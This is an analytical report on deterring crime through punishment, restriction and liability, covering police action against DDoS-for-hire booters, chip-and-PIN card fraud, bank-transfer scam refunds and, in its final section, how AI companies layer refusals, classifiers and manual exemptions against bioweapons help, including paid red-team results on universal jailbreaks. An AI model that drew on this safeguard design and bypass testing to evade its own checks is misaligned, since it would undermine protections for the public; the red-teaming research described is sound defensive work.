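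Most deterrence research concerns offenders whom local police could in principle identify and arrest. The Danish police, for example, already knew who the people on the DNA register were and could arrest them, and those people couldn't change their DNA. Someone who misuses an AI system may have an account in a false name and live in a country that won't extradite them. *Future Crime* (Do and Selvadurai, 2025), an article on the design of cybercrime laws, lists anonymity and transnational reach among the features that make cybercrime hard to detect and investigate. Either can bring the certainty of punishment close to zero, and harsher sentences can't make up for that.

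This varies greatly between offenders. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate is usually easy to identify, lives within reach of the local police, and has a lot to lose from other people's disapproval. The evidence on certainty should apply to that pupil about as well as to a shoplifter. It applies much less to a foreign ransomware gang, and hardly at all to anyone running a downloaded model that keeps no log, at least until they use the output against somebody who can trace it.

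AI companies have one advantage over the police in raising perceived risk, because they can warn every user at the moment of a suspicious request. Such a warning is cheaper and better timed than a poster about burglary. Police actions against websites selling cyberattacks have directly tested whether such threats work online, and for how long. The history of bank cards includes a measured case of fraud moving from one channel to another.

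## Police action against DDoS-for-hire websites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with enough traffic to stop it working. People who can't launch an attack themselves can pay a website known as a booter or stresser to do it, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and some have disrupted online exams at their schools. Most attacks last only five to ten minutes, but they are stronger than the price suggests. For *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) bought attacks on their own equipment. The basic packages, priced at $8 to $20, delivered about 1.4 gigabits per second on average. A $179 premium package peaked at about 20 gigabits per second, roughly a quarter of what the seller had promised.

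Booters resemble hosted AI models in that the provider's machines supply a capability the customer lacks, and the customer loses it if the service closes. Booters also keep records of who ordered what. But an AI company can refuse requests or report customers, while a booter's operator does neither because selling attacks is the whole business. Some booters pose as tools for testing a server's resilience, but they have few legitimate users, so closing them causes little of the disruption to legitimate use that restricting AI can cause. Booters should therefore be an especially favorable case for preventing misuse by closing a service.

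### Counting the attacks

Booters are also useful to study because researchers can count the harm directly. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs about a hundred decoy machines that look like the misconfigured servers through which booters relay much of their traffic. The decoys record each attack's target without passing the traffic on. They cannot show who ordered an attack, and they miss some kinds of attack. However, logs from three booters suggest that over 70% of their attacks were of the kind the decoys are built to detect.

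*Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, used five years of these records and the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. Operators could inflate their totals, but the large falls in these figures coincided with the falls in the decoy data.

To estimate the effect of police action, they fitted a regression to the weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form:

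ln(expected attacks) = constant + 0.010 × weeks elapsed + seasonal effects + effect of an event

The model uses logarithms, so the coefficient of −0.393 for an FBI takedown in December 2018 means that attacks were 32% below the expected number (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.675). Attacks were otherwise growing by about 1% a week, so the reduction cancelled about nine months of growth while it lasted.

They found five periods in which attacks dropped significantly below the expected level, and each began close to a widely reported event.

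| Event | Change worldwide | Duration | Differences between victims' countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | −48% in the UK and −52% in France, both for 15 weeks |
| vDOS sentencing, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | No significant change in the US or Germany |
| Webstresser takedown, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | +146% in the Netherlands |
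| Mirai sentencing, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | No significant change in France or Russia |
| FBI takedown, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | −49% in the US, no significant change in France |

Collier and colleagues looked for the drops first and then matched them to events, which makes it easy to credit the wrong event when several happened close together. They also had no control group of countries that the events could not have affected. They acknowledge these limits and call their causal claims tentative.

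### Closing marketplaces and seizing websites

A takedown punishes the booter's operator, especially if police also arrest them. The takedown is also a capability restriction on customers, who can no longer use the service.

The longest-lasting of the five drops followed the mildest measure. HackForums, a large hacking forum, had a section where booters advertised and customers compared them. Its owner removed the section after a phone call with an FBI agent, and the forum banned booter adverts. Booters could still operate, but people had more trouble finding one that worked. Some of the trade moved to a replacement forum, which opened a few months later and attracted almost 800 members. The 13-week estimate may also include the effect of arrests. In early December 2016, in the middle of that period, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects in a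 joint operation against booter users.

Seizing a single large booter achieved less. Webstresser was about as big as any service on the market when police seized its domain and arrested its alleged administrators. Attacks fell only after two weeks and recovered three weeks later. Some smaller booters disappeared too, probably because they had been reselling Webstresser's attacks. Meanwhile, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues believe these were reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. This was displacement to a different target, and arguably malign.

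The FBI's operation in December 2018 was broader. Agents seized 15 domains, which immediately took seven booters offline, and announced three arrests. Two of the three biggest booters closed, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. Customers were also moving to a type of attack that the decoys cannot detect, so the decoy data probably understate the recovery.

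Kopp and colleagues studied the same takedown using traffic records from two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another. They found that traffic from attackers to the relaying servers fell sharply, but found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of systems under attack. One seized booter was back within three days on a domain registered six months earlier, and customers could log in with their existing passwords.

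The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 or 40 days before the takedown with the same number of days after it. According to the regression by Collier and colleagues, attacks had already been 40% below their expected level for the eight weeks before the FBI acted, so the before-and-after comparison started from an unusually low point. This also makes the 32% figure harder to interpret, because it measures the gap from the expected level and part of that gap already existed. The takedown may have prolonged an existing slump, but it probably also caused some further fall, since the booters' own totals dropped steeply straight afterwards.

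### A bigger operation with a shorter effect

Police went further four years later in Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign against booters. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 the authorities seized another 13, bringing the total to 62, about four times as many as in 2018. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). Some of these researchers had helped the police identify the biggest booters, so they had reason to hope the operation would work.

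Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of those 11 had already lost a domain in December, and their operators had become quicker at setting up a new one.

The operation was a lasting success as measured by visits to known booters. The original sites drew 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the seizures, while their replacements levelled off at roughly 5,000. Vu and colleagues estimate that the returning sites lost 80–90% of their visitors.

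The police action reduced attacks only briefly. Vu and colleagues measured attacks using the Cambridge decoys, a second set of decoys, alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own totals. After the first wave, weekly attacks on the Cambridge decoys fell from around 45,000 to 25,000, and NETSCOUT's count of the attacks most typical of booters fell from about 100,000 to 70,000. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20–40% overall and that the reduction lasted six weeks at most. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources.

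Even the first figure may be too high. Attacks also fell in two of the four sources around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Police prefer to act just before Christmas because attacks tend to rise in the school holidays, but this timing makes it hard to separate the effect of a takedown from other seasonal changes. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

The number of attacks recovered even though the sites that came back did not. Two booters that survived both waves accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, and new, smaller services replaced most of the lost volume. As with American methamphetamine labs after the pharmacy laws, the number of suppliers closed was a poor measure of how much people consumed.

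The simple model of the offender's choice would predict the weak second wave. The first wave drove out the less committed operators, including one who told customers that the income was too risky and two who tried to sell their businesses or find ordinary programming work. The remaining operators had spare domains and could tell customers the new address through their channels on the messaging app Telegram. Seizing their domains again disrupted their business for a day or two.

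### Blocking payments

In 2015 researchers tried to cut off the booters' income instead. They posed as customers of about a dozen services to find out which PayPal accounts received the money, and PayPal then closed the accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2015), a cybercrime news site, the accounts lasted about 3.5 days on average once the campaign began. Some booters went out of business, and more than half a dozen switched to Bitcoin.

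Most of their customers did not switch to Bitcoin. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analysed the leaked database of vDOS, a booter that earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. According to Collier and colleagues' account of that work, only 11% of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Monthly revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 just before the payment block to just over $20,000 about a year later, in the last full month on record, according to the researchers' figures as quoted by PYMNTS, a payments news site.

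If vDOS kept nearly half of its revenue but only about a tenth of its PayPal customers, much of that revenue must have come from people who already used Bitcoin or joined later. The service probably remained profitable until police arrested its alleged operators in September 2016.

The 11% figure is still striking because these people only had to use an unfamiliar payment method to launch another attack. A small increase in effort can therefore matter a great deal to casual offenders. The other 89% did not necessarily give up, since the database covers only one booter and some may have found another that still took PayPal. The measure also depended on customers' reluctance to use Bitcoin, and cryptocurrency has since become the normal way to pay for these services.

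### Do court cases frighten anyone?

Two of the five drops in attacks in the regression followed sentencings, including the largest, a 40% drop after the Mirai sentencing. Yet Collier and colleagues conclude that well-publicised court cases have no consistent effect on attacks.

One reason is that other sentencings made no visible difference. In April 2017 a British court gave the 19-year-old operator of a booter called Titaniumstresser 24 months in custody, and the regression shows no significant drop at that point. There was also no separate drop in September 2018, when a US court sentenced the three men behind Mirai, a network of hijacked devices used in some of the largest attacks of 2016. The fall came in late October, when one of the three received a further sentence of six months' home confinement, community service and $8.6 million in restitution for attacks on Rutgers University.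 It would be odd if would-be attackers ignored the September sentencing but reacted so strongly to the October one. Collier and colleagues note that other events at the time may have disrupted the market, and they label the drop "Mirai sentencing and other actions" in their table.

After a British court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence in the vDOS case, attacks fell by 37% on Russian targets, 30% on French ones and 20% on British ones, with no significant change in the US. This pattern is odd because attackers usually choose victims in their own country. If news of the sentence had caused the fall, Britain should have had one of the largest drops.

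Sentences may still deter some people from using booters. The defendants were mostly operators, and customers rarely faced prosecution, so customers could learn little from these cases about their own risk. The results fit the evidence from ordinary crime that the severity of a punishment matters little if people think they won't be caught. On dark web drug markets, other researchers have found that sellers' revenue rose after a high-profile sentencing.

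### Warning adverts

Police can also reach customers more cheaply by addressing them directly. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) ran Google adverts telling young people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Attacks rose in both the UK and the US during 2017, with trend slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively. While the adverts ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1. Because attacks on UK targets stopped growing but did not decline, Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts deterred new customers but had little effect on existing ones. The UK trend stayed flat until August, after which attacks jumped and growth resumed.

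They doubt that this was deterrence in the usual sense. Many people in booter communities believed that the attacks were more or less legal and did little harm, and the adverts undermined that belief. In Cornish and Clarke's scheme, this would count as removing an excuse.

In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (2023), Moneva and Leukfeldt tested whether the result held elsewhere by evaluating seven national campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They used decoy data from the same Cambridge source to compare the change in attacks in each country with the change over the same weeks in similar countries without adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36.1% in Portugal but rose by 29.6% during the second Dutch campaign.

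Those two results probably owe a good deal to chance. Even if adverts do nothing, seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 30% probability of producing at least one false positive. But the study was too noisy to rule out a useful effect, since a 27% fall in Denmark wasn't statistically significant. Attacks from abroad make any effect harder to detect. In data from one booter, 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands, so if adverts dissuaded a fifth of Dutch attackers, attacks on Dutch targets would fall by only about 10%.

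The British campaign may also have worked because of something other than the adverts. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that NCA officers were visiting potential offenders at home and running workshops for them in the same period. The vDOS sentencing came just as the adverts began, and the Webstresser takedown, which included an arrest in Britain, came before they ended. The comparison with the US accounts for events that affected both countries equally, but it cannot separate the effect of the adverts from that of the home visits, which happened only in Britain. Personal contact is central to focused deterrence, so the visits are a plausible explanation.

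On-screen warnings are closer to what an AI company could do, and experiments with them have also had mixed results. In several studies that Moneva and Leukfeldt review, researchers showed a warning to people who broke into decoy computers. The warning did not reduce the number of intrusions, though in some studies intruders left sooner. Critics note that many of the intruders may have been automated programs, which would not respond to a warning. In another experiment, some warnings halved the number of visits to a barely legal pornography site. A warning may work better on someone who is curious and undecided than on someone who has already broken in.

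The NCA also sent a more aggressive message by setting up fake booters around the time of the December 2022 seizures. It waited for displaced customers to register, then told them they had been dealing with the police, and visited a few of them. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months but had little traffic after roughly the first week. The agency mainly wanted people to distrust every other booter, so that both switching and staying would seem riskier. There is some sign that attitudes changed. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on HackForums than five years earlier and much less confidence that booting is legal, though they can't tell which of the many police measures was responsible.

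### Operation PowerOFF in 2026

Police have since warned far more customers. In April 2026, authorities in 21 countries sent over 75,000 emails and letters to people they had identified as booter users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). They also took down 53 domains, carried out 25 searches and made four arrests. Paganini (2026), in *Operation PowerOFF*, reports that investigators had obtained databases with more than 3 million user accounts.

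Such people are often easier to identify than cybercrime's reputation suggests. When Vu and colleagues logged visits to the domains seized in 2022 and 2023, only about 2% of the sessions came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address. Unskilled offenders who rent a capability are often also unskilled at covering their tracks. Even so, police sent 75,000 warnings, or one for every 40 accounts, and made four arrests, or one for about every 19,000 warnings. Customers who work out these odds will conclude that they may well get a letter but almost certainly won't go to court.

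DDoS-for-hire services are still coming back after police seize their domains. In September 2026 the US Department of Justice took down NightmareStresser, which was advertised as the longest-running platform of its kind. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that the department had already seized one of the service's domains in 2022, that the service had more than 550,000 users, and that officials would not say whether they had arrested anyone this time. FastNetMon's *DDoS News* (2026) describes the seizure as part of Operation PowerOFF and says the service was used for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks.

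The 2026 totals measure police activity and don't show whether attacks fell. But with a list of identified users, police could run a much better test than any of the studies above. They could send the letters to a randomly chosen half of the list first, then use databases seized later to compare how many people in each half kept buying attacks. That would separate the effect of a warning from the effects of Christmas, takedowns and court cases, which no study of booters has yet done. An AI company could run the same experiment more easily with warning messages.

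## Bank cards: chips, PINs and who pays for fraud

Researchers had to estimate booter attacks from decoy machines. Card fraud is easier to measure, because banks record their losses and publish totals for each type of fraud. In the 2000s Britain added chips that made cards much harder to copy, and also changed who paid when someone copied one. The chip is a capability restriction, while the change in who pays is a form of liability that fell on shops and banks and did not change the fraudster's risk.

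### Why a chip is harder to copy than a stripe

A magnetic stripe holds the account number, the expiry date and a verification code, none of which changes. The terminal sends them to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks that they belong together, so anyone who copies the stripe has all the data the bank checks.

A chip produces a new code for every payment. Sullivan, in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*, describes the steps:

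1. The chip combines the card's data with a number unique to that payment, such as a serial number.
2. It encrypts the result with a secret key, which gives a code for that payment alone.
3. The terminal sends the code to the bank.
4. The bank works out what the code should be and checks that nobody has used it before.

A thief who records a payment gets a code that the bank won't accept twice, and can't produce the next one without the key. The PIN protects against someone who has stolen the genuine card. The protection against copying depends on the type of chip. The first cards that French banks issued under the current international standard used a fixed code, which fraudsters learned to defeat, and the banks had to replace them between 2005 and 2008. The more lasting weakness was the stripe, which chip cards kept so that they would work in places without chip terminals.

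### Charging whoever had not upgraded

British banks bore most of the losses from card fraud, but shops had to pay for the new terminals. King (2012), in *Chip-and-PIN*, reports that shops thought this unfair because the banks would get the benefit. The card networks responded by changing the rules on liability. Under the new rules, which King says took effect in July 2005, a shop without a chip terminal had to pay for any fraud on a chip card that such a terminal would have prevented. The bank still paid if it had issued a card with only a stripe, or if both sides had upgraded.

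According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS* (2006), the scheme began operating in January 2005 and PINs became compulsory in equipped shops in February 2006. The switch was almost complete by August 2006. The new rule probably made shops switch sooner, but the rollout had started in 2003, so the rule's separate effect is unknown.

### Where the fraud went

Losses from counterfeit cards rose by 17% in 2004, according to Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK*. The table shows how losses changed afterwards, in millions of pounds and without adjusting for inflation. Card-not-present fraud means using stolen card details online, by phone or by post. The 2011 total comes from Sullivan, and the other figures come from Electronic Payments International, PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011), Finextra's *UK card fraud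 losses fall to 11-year low* and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| Year | Counterfeit | Lost or stolen | Card-not-present | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 114.4 | 150.8 | 504.8 |
| 2005 | 96.8 | 89.0 | 183.2 | 439.4 |
| 2006 | 98.6 | 68.5 | 212.7 | 427.0 |
| 2007 | 144.3 | 56.2 | 290.5 | 535.2 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 54.1 | 328.4 | 609.9 |
| 2009 | 80.9 | 47.7 | 266.4 | 440.0 |
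| 2010 | 47.6 | 44.4 | 226.9 | 365.4 |
| 2011 | 36.1 | 50.1 | 220.9 | 341 |
| 2016 | 36.9 | 96.3 | 432.3 | 618.1 |
| 2021 | 4.7 | 77.2 | 412.5 | 524.5 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 109.8 | 423.5 | 594.9 |

Losses on lost and stolen cards halved in four years, as one would expect once cards required a PIN. Counterfeit losses fell at first, then rose above their old level because criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries without chip terminals. Fraud abroad on UK cards rose from £117 million in 2006 to £230 million in 2008. It fell to £94 million by 2010, after many shops and cash machines on the European mainland had switched to chips. King reports that counterfeit losses inside the UK fell from £46 million in 2006 to £17 million in 2010.

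Fraud shifted towards countries that kept the magnetic stripe. The Netherlands switched to chips later than most of its neighbours, and its losses from copied cards rose from €2.5 million in 2005 to nearly €40 million in 2011. The United States accounted for 14% of cross-border fraud on UK cards in 2005 and 23% in 2010. By 2014, 47% of cross-border counterfeit transactions on UK debit cards took place there, according to Electronic Payments International (2015).

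The growth in card-not-present fraud is harder to interpret because people were also buying far more online while losses rose by £178 million between 2004 and 2008. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) reports that online shopping grew by 524% between 2001 and 2008 and card-not-present losses by 243%. Losses per pound spent online therefore fell by about 45%, though the loss figures also include phone and mail orders.

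The same figures allow a rough estimate of displacement. They imply that card-not-present losses were about £96 million in 2001 and were already growing by 16% a year before chip and PIN. At that rate they would have reached £277 million in 2008. The actual figure was about £52 million higher, so perhaps 30% of the rise since 2004 was displacement and the rest would have happened anyway. This estimate relies on a trend drawn through only two data points.

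Chip and PIN was meant to stop three kinds of fraud: counterfeiting, the use of lost or stolen cards, and the theft of new cards from the post. Together they cost £317 million in 2004 and £234 million in 2008, a fall of £83 million. These totals include counterfeiting that moved abroad, so the fall already allows for it. Subtracting the £52 million of displacement to card-not-present fraud leaves a net gain of £31 million, a little over a third of the fall. If the whole £178 million rise in card-not-present fraud was displacement, no gain was left in 2008.

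By 2010 the same three kinds of fraud had fallen by £217 million to £100 million, while card-not-present losses were £76 million above their 2004 level. Even if that whole increase was fraud displaced from the other three kinds, about 65% of the reduction remained. Chip and PIN wasn't the only cause, because online shops were also adopting 3-D Secure, which asks the customer for a password or PIN at the checkout. In surveys of UK internet merchants, 25% accepted it in 2007 and at least 59% in 2011.

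Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, compared the new cards to a bulldozer that had diverted the flow of fraud without damming it. That was a fair description in 2008, but it became less accurate once the places fraudsters had moved to were better protected too. Total losses in 2025 were close to the 2008 peak in cash terms, but were about 0.06% of card spending, compared with 0.12% in 2008 and 0.14% in 2004.

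### Why chips did less in the United States

American card networks introduced a similar liability rule in October 2015 but exempted petrol stations until 2020. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, found that counterfeit losses fell from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016. All in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, but remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The overall fraud rate stayed at about 13.5 cents per $100 spent. Remote fraud also grew faster than remote spending, which suggests that some fraud moved from in-person to remote payments, though two years of data can't establish much.

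Longer records for debit cards suggest that little fraud moved to card-not-present payments. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the card-not-present fraud rate on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, before most shops had chip terminals, and more slowly in the next two years. Remote debit payments on these networks grew fivefold in value between 2011 and 2021, so most of the increase in losses probably came from the growth of online shopping.

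One reason fraudsters didn't move may be that counterfeit and stolen cards still worked. In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025), Hayashi found that counterfeit fraud on the same networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 by 2021. The rate in France and Australia that year was about 0.1 cents. Terminals could still fall back on the stripe. These networks also never required a PIN, and losses on lost and stolen cards almost tripled. On the smaller debit networks, which traditionally use PINs, counterfeit fraud roughly halved between 2015 and 2021.

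According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, banks that issue debit cards bore 59.8% of fraud losses in 2011 and 28.3% in 2023, while the merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%. Part of this shift reflects the growth of online purchases, where merchants usually bear the fraud losses. Liability for failing to adopt a safeguard can only do as much good as the safeguard itself. Making shops liable persuaded most of them to install chip terminals, but fraud stayed high because the cards could still be used in the old, weaker way.

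### When banks could blame their customers

Anderson is better known for an argument about who should pay when a customer disputes a withdrawal from a cash machine. *The economics of information security* (Lippard, 2007) explains that American rules made the bank liable, while British rules left the loss with the customer until Britain later changed its position. Although British banks could leave these losses with customers, they spent more on security and suffered more fraud, as Anderson and his co-author Tyler Moore observe in a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). They suggest that the reason was moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears the cost. Bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, and became careless.

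Customers could have done little about most of this fraud. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson's survey of failures in retail banking systems, found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, which only the bank could fix. More generally, Moore and Anderson (2011) argue in *Economics and Internet Security* that systems often fail because the organisations that defend them don't bear the full costs of failure. It follows that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm, a principle also raised in arguments over whether AI developers should pay for misuse.

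The comparison is at most suggestive, because it covers very few countries and Britain and the United States differed in other ways. King attributes Britain's higher rate of card fraud in 2004 to shops that often accepted payments without checking with the bank first. That would not explain fraud at cash machines, but it shows that something other than liability could produce a gap between two countries.

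Another objection to chip and PIN itself is that it gave banks a new reason to refuse refunds. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* argues that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of a Cambridge security group, describes customers who were refused refunds because the banks' records showed that someone had used the chip and PIN. The banks inferred that the customer had been negligent, although researchers had shown that those records could be wrong. One woman could not get a refund for transactions on a card she had never requested or received.

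Official fraud figures leave out losses that banks refuse to refund, so some of the fall in the table may come from fraud that customers paid for themselves. Nobody has published the amount. Financial firms received 483,666 complaints about disputed charges in the first half of 2012, but it is unclear how many involved fraud. The industry held that innocent victims should not lose any money.

This objection applies most strongly to lost and stolen cards, where a correct PIN makes the customer look responsible. It explains the fall in counterfeiting abroad after 2008 less well, since those copies used the stripe. It may also apply to 3-D Secure, because at least one bank's terms made customers liable for every use of it. The estimate that 65% of the gain remained in 2010 could therefore be too high.

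### Refunds for bank-transfer scams

Britain has since moved liability the other way for a different fraud, the authorised push payment (APP) scam. In these scams, a criminal tricks someone into transferring money, for instance to a fake investment scheme, and doesn't need to steal a card or password. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, put losses from APP scams at £576.4 million in 2025, almost as much as all card fraud.

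Banks used to refund victims under a voluntary code. Refunds for eligible victims became mandatory in October 2024 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per case (Payment Expert, *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’*, 2026). The split gives the bank that holds the scammer's account a financial reason to investigate that account.

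In the first year, firms repaid £173 million, 88% of the money lost in eligible scams, and customers made about 15% fewer claims than the year before, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). By the end of March 2026, firms had repaid £316 million in total, still 88% of eligible losses, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports. The rule excludes many losses because it covers only consumers, small businesses and small charities, and only domestic transfers over one payment system. Across all APP scams in 2025, victims got back 61% of their money, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

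The regulator also commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports the evaluation's main estimates, that the policy reduced losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. The firms with the worst records improved most, as one would expect if the incentive was working. The evaluation itself, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), found that firms had strengthened their controls since 2023 and that the refund rule was a significant reason, though not the only one, so in this case liability led firms to adopt more restrictions of their own.

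Frontier's £73 million estimate seems to conflict with UK Finance's figures, in which APP losses rose by 19% in 2025. Both can be right, because Frontier estimated the policy's effect on the scams it covers, while UK Finance counts every APP scam in the year the bank confirms it. Some investment and romance scams confirmed in 2025 began years earlier. But the regulator's own data also show larger sums, with firms repaying a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 despite 6% fewer eligible claims than two quarters before.

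The mix of scams has changed too. Losses from scams that redirect a genuine payment, for example with a fake invoice, fell by roughly £20 million in 2025, while losses to sellers and investment schemes that were fraudulent from the start rose by about £110 million. Banks can catch the first kind by checking the recipient's name, but in the second kind the customer trusts the recipient, so a warning does little. Some criminals may have switched from the first kind to the second, but the rise is far too large for that to explain all of it. In *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, Frontier Economics judges that the rule's benefits probably outweigh both its costs to firms and any shift of fraud to payments it doesn't cover.

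Another worry was that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports no evidence of significant moral hazard or of firms leaving the market. The regulator points out that firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. That figure is weak evidence of how customers behave, since it measures how strictly firms judge them. Claims also fell during the first year, which is more reassuring.

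Critics quoted by Payment Expert call the scheme an "expensive refund mechanism" that does not stop the scams. UK Finance wants social media and telecoms companies to do more to block the routes criminals use. If liability belongs with whoever can prevent the harm, online platforms should arguably share the cost of the scams they carry. But scams that started online made up only a little over 30% of APP losses in 2025, despite being about two-thirds of cases, City AM reports.

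## Refusals and filters against help with biological weapons

Nobody could make good the loss from a deliberately caused epidemic. Card fraud is different because a bank can pay back stolen money, so much of the argument there is about who should bear the loss. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7–13 million excess deaths and cost $13.8 trillion in lost output. Even a 1% yearly chance of an attack on that scale means an expected loss of $138 billion a year, not counting deaths.

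Punishment also does little to deter some potential attackers. They may expect to die in the attack, or work for a government that protects them. In the simple model of the offender's choice, S is zero for such people, so only restriction affects them. Anthropic adds that defences against biological weapons are hard to build and that an attack might come without warning.

The probability of an attack is much harder to estimate than the damage. Terrorists have rarely used biological or chemical weapons, and casualties have been limited. For new kinds of weapon made by well-resourced groups, Anthropic multiplies three guesses, according to the commentator Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*: a 1–10% chance that a given group tries, a 1–10% chance that it succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used or escapes. The result ranges from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each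 group. Zvi thinks several of these inputs are too low. Restriction can be justified without a precise figure, but how much inconvenience to legitimate users it can justify depends heavily on which end of the range is right.

### How a hosted model is guarded

The first layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It is weak by itself. Anthropic says anyone can search the internet and find effective ways around the refusals of most current models.

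The second layer is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks the conversation. Its developer writes rules describing allowed and forbidden content, generates example conversations from them, and trains the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Anthropic's early version used one classifier for the user's question and another for the model's answer. A newer version reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which can stop the answer. When that happens on Fable 5, a top-tier Claude model released in June 2026, the user gets an answer from a less capable model.

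A third layer examines conversations together, since a long project can consist of questions that each seem harmless. Software can search stored conversations more slowly and thoroughly than a live filter can. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had put less emphasis on this analysis because the results were not useful enough to act on, though its investigators still follow up on suspicious accounts. It also hires firms to watch black markets for ways to bypass its safeguards, and pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new bypass that works generally. More than 100 hackers take part in a typical month.

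Some researchers need answers that the filters block. Anthropic checks these researchers by hand and can exempt them. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them, not counting US government users with security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to named employees rather than to all staff. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Each exemption also creates an insider whose account is worth stealing, like the access cards of Rotterdam's port workers.

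### How well the filters hold

Attackers most want a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on most forbidden questions in a subject, so that they don't need a new trick for each one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several generations of Anthropic's filters by paying people to attack them. The attackers had to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a serious breach if it worked on more than five of the questions and its answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

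| Filter | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per 100,000 queries | General bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, after 27 hours each on average |
| One check on question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, after 100 hours |
| The same idea in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None with close to full detail |

The breach rate halved, but the counts are small. If the first two filters were equally strong, the second would do at least this well by chance about one time in four. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found general bypasses for the two-stage filter, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found a general bypass that produced full answers to all eight questions in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version.

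Automated tests give a rougher idea of the share of attacks blocked. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 86% of a large set of machine-written attacks succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded after the company added the first classifiers. A determined person can keep trying until an attack works, so the hours needed to find one are more informative than the percentage.

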